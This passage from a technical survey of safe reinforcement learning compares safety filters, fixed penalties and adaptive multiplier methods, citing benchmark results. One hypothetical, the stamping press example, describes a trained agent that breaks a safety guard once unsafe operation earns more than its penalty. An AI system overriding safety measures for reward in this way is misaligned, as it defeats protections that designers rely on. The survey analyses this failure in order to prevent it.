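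If the filter is part of the environment, the agent learns the values of the actions it proposes, and those values are the same for every proposed speed above 2. If the filter is part of the policy, the agent learns the values of the actions it executes and calculates how changing its proposal would change the executed action. Changing the proposed speed from 8 to 7.9 doesn't change the executed speed, so the calculated improvement is zero.

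Markgraf and colleagues prove that both placements have the same optimal values. For some algorithms with randomised policies, the individual learning steps are also identical. The placement matters for policies that do not randomise. Agents with such policies did better with the filter in the environment on three of four test tasks, and the two placements were close on the fourth. Some agents with the filter in the policy failed to learn. When the filter is in the environment, errors in the learned values can help, because an inexact estimate is not completely flat above the limit.

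Oh and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out this problem, because it concerns the return an agent reaches if its algorithm converges, not how easily a neural network reaches that return.

A common remedy is to keep the filter and subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to w times the squared distance between the proposed and the executed action. With w = 0.5, proposals of 3, 5 and 8 incur penalties of 0.5, 4.5 and 18, so the agent has a reason to lower its proposal. Safety doesn't depend on this penalty, because the filter blocks unsafe actions whatever w is. The best safe policy also needn't incur any penalty, since the agent can propose the safe action itself. But the size of w can still affect learning, and on a pendulum task large values made the results much worse. With a comparable correction, agents with the filter in the policy did as well as or better than those with it in the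 environment, but took 3 to 12 times as long to train.

### When no permitted action remains

A filter's model may also be wrong. Suppose the floor near the stairwell is wet, so the robot needs two steps to lose each unit of speed, but its filter assumes a dry floor. The robot is again 5 metres from the edge at a speed of 2, and the filter lets it keep its speed. It is then 3 metres from the edge and needs 4 metres to stop, so it falls whatever it does. A filter that always assumed a wet floor would have made the robot brake in time, but it would also slow the robot needlessly on dry days. Yun and colleagues' guarantee requires a model without random effects, and they leave uncertain dynamics to future work.

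A wrong model, an unexpected push or a bad starting position can all bring the agent to a state with no permitted action. A projection then has no solution, and Markgraf and colleagues define theirs only for states with at least one permitted action. A mask can fail less visibly. If the program replaces every action's score with the same large negative number, the agent chooses at random among the forbidden actions.

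When all available actions are risky, an agent with a penalty can still rank them. Suppose someone bumps into a robot near an edge. If the robot brakes, it falls with probability 0.3, and if it swerves, it falls with probability 0.6. A rule that forbids any risk of falling excludes both actions. With a penalty of p for falling, the expected penalties are 0.3p and 0.6p, so the robot brakes unless swerving earns at least 0.3p more reward. If the penalty increases with the height of the fall, the robot also takes height into account.

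This ranking can still be poor. If a fall is certain and every fall has the same penalty, discounting favours the action that delays the fall, even if the robot then falls harder. The agent also needs accurate values for such states. An agent trained with a perfect filter never entered them during training, so adding a penalty to its reward would not have taught it what to do there.

Practical filters therefore need a fallback for these cases. The filters of Oh and colleagues switch to the emergency policy, which keeps the car away from walls and pillars as well as it can, even when it cannot guarantee success. Like a penalty, this policy relies on a score for bad outcomes, but that score is separate from the task reward. A robot with such a fallback would brake near the stairwell no matter how much task reward it could earn by swerving.

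## Learning under a penalty

A designer with neither a model of the environment nor a known safe region cannot build a filter, so the agent must learn what is dangerous from the rewards, penalties and costs it receives. For an agent that maximises its return exactly, a penalty's size matters only in whether it exceeds a threshold. An agent that is still learning also has to discover the penalty, and the penalty's size affects how well it learns the rest of its task.

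### Learning from failures

Suppose the parcel robot knows nothing about the stairwell. It tries the corridor once, for a return of 5.9, and then takes the short cut as long as the short cut's average return is higher. With a penalty of 30, the short cut returns 9 on a run without a fall and −27 on a run with one. Until the robot falls, it has no evidence against the short cut, and the first fall comes on the tenth run on average. If the first fall comes within the first 11 runs, which has a probability of 69%, the robot switches to the corridor. If it comes later, the short cut's average stays above 5.9, and the robot keeps taking it until further falls bring the average down.

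With a penalty of 300, one fall is enough if it happens within the first 90 runs, which is almost certain. A larger penalty therefore reduces the number of falls but cannot prevent the first one.

Rare failures are harder to learn from. If crossing the loading bay carries a collision risk of 1 in 1,000, a robot crosses 1,000 times on average before its first collision, however large the penalty is. An early collision can also make the robot underestimate the value of crossing. With a penalty of 1,000, crossing is worthwhile if it gains 2 over going round, because the expected penalty is only 1. But if the robot has a collision in its first 499 crossings, which has a probability of 39%, its average result from crossing becomes worse than going round. If it then stops crossing, it never collects the evidence that would correct its estimate.

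Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) point out in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* that designers usually define the cost as a positive number in unsafe states and zero everywhere else. The agent then learns nothing from a collision about the risk in neighbouring states, so it has to visit many unsafe states to learn where the danger is.

A separate limit on expected cost does not remove this problem. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of eight simulated robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, and measures how far four constrained methods exceeded their cost limit during training. All four exceeded it noticeably in two navigation tasks. In a third task, where a humanoid robot had to run without breaking a speed limit, three of the four exceeded the cost limit during training, although the finished policies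 of all four complied. One of the methods, P3O, raises the weight on costs while they are over the limit. Its excess, averaged over all of training, was larger than the limit itself.

### When the best return is unknown

The thresholds for a sufficient penalty depend on the highest return an agent could get by acting unsafely. A designer often knows only the returns of the agents trained so far, which may be much lower.

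In the stamping press example, leaving the guard on returns 10. Suppose the designer believes the press can earn at most 3 per step without its guard. Breaking the guard would then return 27 − p, where p is the penalty, so any penalty above 17 would be enough. The designer chooses 25 to leave a margin. The agent passes every test, because 3 per step is also the most it has learned to earn from an unguarded press. After further training, it learns to earn 5 per step. Breaking the guard now returns 45 − 25 = 20, so the agent breaks it, although no test of the earlier agent could have revealed that it would.

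To verify that the penalty is large enough, the designer needs an upper bound on the return, such as a cap on the reward per step. A loose cap leads to a larger penalty than necessary. If the designer knows only that the press earns at most 100 per step, the penalty has to exceed 890, although anything above 35 would be enough.

### When the penalty is too large

A penalty far above the threshold does no harm if the agent maximises exactly and outcomes are certain, but it can harm an agent that is still learning. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) note in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* that returns rise during training, so a penalty that suits the trained agent can outweigh everything the agent earns early in training. They think it plausible that the agent then focuses only on the penalty and quickly settles on a poor policy.

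Large penalties also make values harder to estimate. Many algorithms train a neural network to predict returns by minimising its squared error, so one error of 1,000 on a failed run counts as much as a million errors of 1 on ordinary runs. Even a 1% error in predicting a penalty of 1,000 is 10, which is as large as the reward for a delivery. *CSPO* adds that large penalty weights can amplify the noise in policy updates and make the agent too cautious.

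Tomilin and colleagues varied the penalty in their version of Sauté RL, in which the agent receives a fixed penalty at every step once it has used up its budget. They set the budget to 25 and trained three agents for each penalty value. The table gives the average reward, with the average cost in brackets.

| Penalty per step | Reaching goals | Pushing a block | Reaching with an arm |
|---|---|---|---|
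| 1 | 34.6 (93.6) | 16.6 (48.4) | 24.8 (12.1) |
| 5 | 20.1 (92.8) | −12.4 (7.6) | −27.7 (8.8) |
| 20 | −11.2 (12.2) | −26.4 (4.5) | −135.3 (7.9) |

A penalty of 5 kept two of the agents well within the budget but hardly changed the cost of reaching goals. The loss of reward may be smaller than it looks. The published reward for the arm cannot fall below zero, so its negative figures probably include the penalties.

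Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar experiment with SafeLife, a set of grid puzzles in which live cells form patterns. The agent receives a penalty with weight λ for disturbing patterns that are not part of its task.

When the task was to remove certain patterns, penalty weights (λ) below about 0.35 made little difference to either performance or safety. Above that, performance dropped quickly, but side effects fell to almost nothing only at higher weights, so the agent did badly on both in between. An agent that exactly maximised the penalised reward would not do this, because as λ rises it gives up reward only in exchange for fewer side effects. The agents trained at these intermediate weights had therefore failed to learn the best policy for their penalty.

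The agents did worse on the other two tasks. In the pattern-creation task, every agent scored lower overall than one that did nothing, under a scoring rule that weighted side effects heavily. In the navigation task, agents could cross a region of fragile green patterns or one of robust yellow patterns, which soon recover from any disturbance. Larger penalties tended to reduce side effects, but no penalty made the agents reliably choose the yellow region. The difficulty was telling the two kinds of pattern apart, which an agent with a separate limit on side effects would also have to learn to do.

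### A penalty that adjusts itself

Instead of choosing the penalty, the designer can state a limit and let an algorithm search for the penalty during training. Reward Constrained Policy Optimization, or RCPO, is an influential early version for neural networks. In Tessler and colleagues' main experiments, the cost is the torque that a simulated robot applies to its joints, and the average torque has to stay below 25% to prolong the life of the motors. Training proceeds as follows:

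1. The multiplier λ, which serves as the penalty per unit of cost, starts at zero.
2. The agent acts, and the algorithm records the reward r and the cost c of each step.
3. A network called the critic learns to predict the discounted sum of r − λc.
4. The algorithm changes the policy slightly to raise this predicted sum.
5. The algorithm compares the measured average cost with the limit d and sets λ to λ + η(average cost − d), or to zero if the result is negative. Here η is a small step size.
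6. The agent acts again with the new policy and the new λ.

λ rises by 0.12η if the average torque is 37% and falls by 0.05η if it is 20%. The critic learns fastest and λ changes most slowly, so that the policy has time to adapt to each value of λ.

The designer no longer needs to know the highest possible return. If all rewards double, λ rises until the cost is back at the limit. Tessler and colleagues prove that the process converges to a policy within the limit under two conditions. The step sizes must shrink suitably, and the agent must not be able to get stuck at a policy whose cost exceeds the limit but which no small change would reduce.

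They compared RCPO with fixed penalties on six robots. The table gives the return, with the average torque in brackets.

| Robot | No penalty | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 100 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 94 (30.4%) | 17 (32.8%) | 12 (2.4%) | 73 (24.0%) |
| Walker | 3,364 (24.6%) | 824 (13.6%) | 266 (17.8%) | 592 (25.2%) |
| Hopper | 2,611 (31.5%) | 866 (15.7%) | 329 (14.3%) | 1,139 (26.0%) |
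| Humanoid | 617 (28.6%) | 1,152 (28.5%) | 119 (30.5%) | 606 (24.3%) |
| Half-cheetah | 2,990 (37.8%) | 0 (13.9%) | −2 (13.9%) | 1,547 (26.7%) |
| Ant | 1,313 (36.7%) | 1,012 (16.6%) | 957 (16.7%) | 1,032 (15.2%) |

A penalty of 0.1 worked well for the ant, but it left the half-cheetah with no reward and the swimmer over the limit. The humanoid used more torque with a penalty of 100 than with none, which again suggests that learning failed. RCPO met the limit on three robots and exceeded it by at most 1.7 percentage points on the others. The only other fixed penalty tested was 0.00001, so one tuned to each robot might have done better. An adaptive penalty can also reduce reward. The walker stayed within the limit without any penalty and received more than five times as much reward as with RCPO.

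λ starts at zero and rises only after costs exceed the limit, so the agent begins training as if it had no safety requirement. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) notes that RCPO cannot guarantee that the agent meets the limit during training, and that RCPO's learning rates can be hard to tune.

The delay can also cause oscillation. While the cost is above the limit, λ keeps rising, even if the agent is already improving. So λ peaks just as the cost falls to the limit, which makes the agent more cautious than necessary. Then λ falls until the agent exceeds the limit again.

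### Sharp and smooth penalties

An algorithm can also penalise only the part of the expected cost that exceeds the limit. Suppose that for each unit of excess x, the agent's return rises by 10. With a smooth penalty of ρx², the agent maximises

10x − ρx²,

and the best excess is x = 5/ρ. This is 0.5 for ρ = 10 and 0.005 for ρ = 1,000, but it is not zero for any finite ρ, because the penalty has no slope at the limit itself.

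With a sharp penalty of κx, the agent maximises (10 − κ)x, so the best excess is zero for any κ above 10. Such a penalty is called exact because a finite weight gives the same solution as the constraint. The disadvantage is that the penalty's slope jumps from zero to κ at the limit, where small errors in the estimated cost can switch the penalty on or off.

Adding a multiplier λ can make a smooth penalty exact. The agent then maximises (10 − λ)x − ρx², so the best excess x is (10 − λ)/(2ρ), which reaches zero when λ reaches 10. This works because the multiplier term has slope λ at the limit, where the smooth penalty's slope is zero.

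A sharp penalty on expected cost can single out a policy that exactly meets a risk budget, which no fixed penalty for falls could do. Suppose the parcel robot's owner accepts falls in 5% of runs, which corresponds to an expected discounted cost of 0.045. If an algorithm subtracts κ times any excess in expected cost over 0.045 from the robot's expected return, then for every κ above 24.4 the best policy is to take the short cut in exactly half of the runs. This works because the penalty depends on an average over all runs. The designer cannot attach it to a single fall, since whether a fall counts as excess depends on how often the robot falls in other runs.

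Like the method of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, which keeps adjusting λ after training, these methods impose explicit constraints, since the designer states the limit separately. But they work like implicit constraints, in that no action is forbidden and the agent avoids costly behaviour only because it scores less. *CSPO* describes the limit in multiplier methods as "enforced indirectly through the growth of λ". Because training adjusts λ, the designer doesn't have to search for a weight, but the agent still learns by exceeding the limit.

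### Earlier and stronger corrections

Recent methods try to reduce the time that the agent spends above the limit. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, change the shape of the penalty in an algorithm called IP3O. If x is the expected cost minus the limit, the penalty is η times

- x, if x is zero or more;
- α(e^(x/α) − 1), if x is negative.

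Below the limit the penalty is negative, so the agent earns a bonus for keeping some distance from the limit. With α = 1 and η = 1, the bonus is 0.63 at one unit below the limit and 0.99 at five units below. The bonus can never exceed 1, so the agent gains little from extreme caution. The slope just below the limit equals the slope just above it, which removes the corner.

Hazra and colleagues state that if η is at least as large as the best Lagrange multiplier, IP3O has the same solution as the constrained problem. This cannot be right in general. Suppose that each unit of unused budget costs the agent 1 in return, so that the best multiplier is 1, and let η = 2 and α = 1. If the agent leaves u units unused, its score changes by

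−u + 2(1 − e^(−u)),

which is highest at u = ln 2, or about 0.69. The agent therefore stops short of the limit and gives up some return. The proof relies on an inequality that fails just below the limit. The unused budget in this example is α ln η, so a small α keeps the loss small.

In the experiments, IP3O had the fewest violations overall on two of three sets of tasks and came close to the best method on the third. The designer still has to choose α, which Hazra and colleagues set to 0.1, 0.5 or 1 depending on the tasks. In tests on two running robots, α = 0.1 gave higher rewards but frequent violations, and values above 0.5 did not significantly improve safety.

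*CSPO* keeps the multiplier and adds a correction that applies only while the cost is above the limit. The correction depends on how sensitive the cost is to the policy's parameters. Suppose the cost exceeds the limit by 10. If changing the parameters by one unit lowers the cost by 5, a change of 2 units is enough, but if it lowers the cost by only 0.5, the change must be 20 units. The algorithm aims to move a fraction α of this distance, so the correction is larger when the cost is less sensitive and smaller when a large step would overshoot. Since the correction disappears within the limit, it does not change the solution of the constrained problem.

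The researchers tested the algorithm on nine tasks with a cost limit of 25 and five training runs per method, and compared it with PPO-Lag, which adjusts a multiplier much as RCPO does. When a small robot had to reach goals among hazards, the new algorithm took an average of 3.1 rounds of training to bring the cost back within the limit, compared with 7.1 for PPO-Lag, and exceeded the limit 66 times, compared with 112. When the robot had to press buttons, the new algorithm also recovered faster but exceeded the limit more often, 104 times compared with 83. Each round lasted 20,000 steps, so its average recovery in the goal task still took about 62,000 steps of training above the limit.

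On all four navigation tasks, the algorithm had the highest return of any method that met the limit. On the half-cheetah, it earned 2,008, while another method that met the limit earned 2,871. Tomilin and colleagues found that averages over five training runs were still uncertain by about 22%, so small differences in such comparisons are not reliable.

### Subtracting costs or adjusting a multiplier

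CRAX compares a fixed penalty with an adaptive one. Both agents use PPO, a standard algorithm that keeps each policy update small. PPOCost subtracts the cost from the reward with a weight of 1, while PPOLag adjusts the weight during training. Each agent trained for 500 million steps, ten times on each task at each level, and a finished policy counted as safe if its average cost per run was below 25.

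| Method | Safe, level 1 | Safe, level 2 | Safe, level 3 | Safe overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring costs | 25% | 12% | 0% | 12% |
| PPOCost | 88% | 38% | 25% | 50% |
| PPOLag | 88% | 100% | 100% | 96% |

PPOLag failed only once, with an average cost of 25.3, while PPOCost's failures had costs between 34 and 418. The same weight of 1 was too small for some tasks and larger than necessary for others. At level 1, PPOCost had a cost of 151 when pushing a block round hazards, but a cost of only 1 when the humanoid had to respect a speed limit. On the humanoid task, PPOLag used more of its budget, with a cost of 12, and earned 10% more reward than PPOCost.

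This is strong evidence against using the same fixed penalty for every task, but weaker evidence against penalties in general, because Tomilin and colleagues tuned settings of the constrained methods and left PPOCost's weight at 1. A designer who adjusted the weight for each task would probably do better, but only through the trial and error that a limit is meant to avoid.

PPOLag's safety also reduced its reward. In the hardest version of one task, a six-legged robot had to walk with four of its feet off the ground. PPOLag earned a reward of 0.0 with a cost of 1.4, while PPOCost earned 17.5 with a cost of 116. Among the methods tested, P3O and FOCOPS, another constrained method, most often produced the safe policy with the highest reward.

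In the block-pushing task, restricting PPOLag to smaller policy updates raised its reward from 25 to 81 while its cost stayed at the limit. Differences in reward between constrained methods may therefore come partly from ordinary learning settings unrelated to safety.

### Penalties before a collision

Marchesini and colleagues defend penalties and try to make them more informative. A designer uses the robot's size and speed to write rules such as "do not drive forward when an obstacle is this close". Each rule names a region of states and an action to avoid there. When the robot enters such a region, the algorithm samples other states from it and computes the policy network's action in each. The penalty is the share of these states in which the network selects the forbidden action. If the network selects driving forward in 40 of 100 sampled states, the penalty is 0.4. The penalty falls as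 the policy improves. The robot can therefore learn from a penalty without hitting anything. If it has a collision that the rules don't cover, the algorithm adds a rule for the surrounding states.

In simulated navigation tasks, agents with this penalty had fewer collisions than agents with ordinary cost penalties or constraints, and still earned good returns. Much of the advantage comes from the designer's knowledge, which the other agents lacked. Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge that such rules are hard to write when the designer does not know how the robot moves, and that the method offers no guarantee.

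They prefer penalties to constraints because a penalty does not restrict exploration or require the agent to estimate future costs separately. A penalty may also leave the best policy for the original task unchanged, though they concede that this does not hold for navigation, where a safe robot has to go around obstacles. They cite RCPO, the method of Tessler and colleagues, as evidence for penalties. But RCPO adjusts its penalty to meet a stated limit, so its success only supports using penalties to enforce such a limit.

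A fixed penalty has the practical advantage of working with any reinforcement learning algorithm, since it changes only the reward. Many constrained methods adjust a policy's parameters directly, and Tessler and colleagues note that such methods do not suit algorithms that learn action values and pick the action with the highest value. A fixed penalty also needs no second learning rate.

The case for a limit is that the designer can state it in meaningful units, such as falls per hundred runs or average torque, without knowing how much reward the agent can earn. Constrained methods also have settings, but these may affect safety less than a penalty's weight does. When Tomilin and colleagues varied the settings of PPOLag and two other constrained methods on two navigation tasks, the cost stayed within about 1.5 of the limit in all but one case.

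### When the limit is zero

Most of these experiments allow some failure. Tomilin and colleagues tested limits of 15, 25 and 35, and the main comparisons for IP3O and CSPO use 25. A robot can therefore count as safe while breaking its speed limit in every run. These results provide evidence about risk budgets, where there are already theoretical reasons to prefer a separate limit, but little about tasks in which the agent must never fail.

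At a limit of zero, the multiplier update becomes

λ ← λ + η × average cost.

Costs are never negative, so λ can only rise. If outcomes are certain and a safe policy exists, λ stops rising once the agent stops failing, and the algorithm may find a sufficient penalty without knowing the highest return. If the agent later discovers a way to fail that earns more reward, λ rises again, but only after new failures. If every action carries some risk, λ never stops rising, and the agent eventually gives up almost any reward for a tiny reduction in risk. The theory behind IP3O and CSPO doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that some policy has an expected cost strictly below the limit.

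Yun and colleagues came closer to a ban on failure in their comparison of penalties and filters, because they counted a run as unsafe if even one step fell outside the limits.
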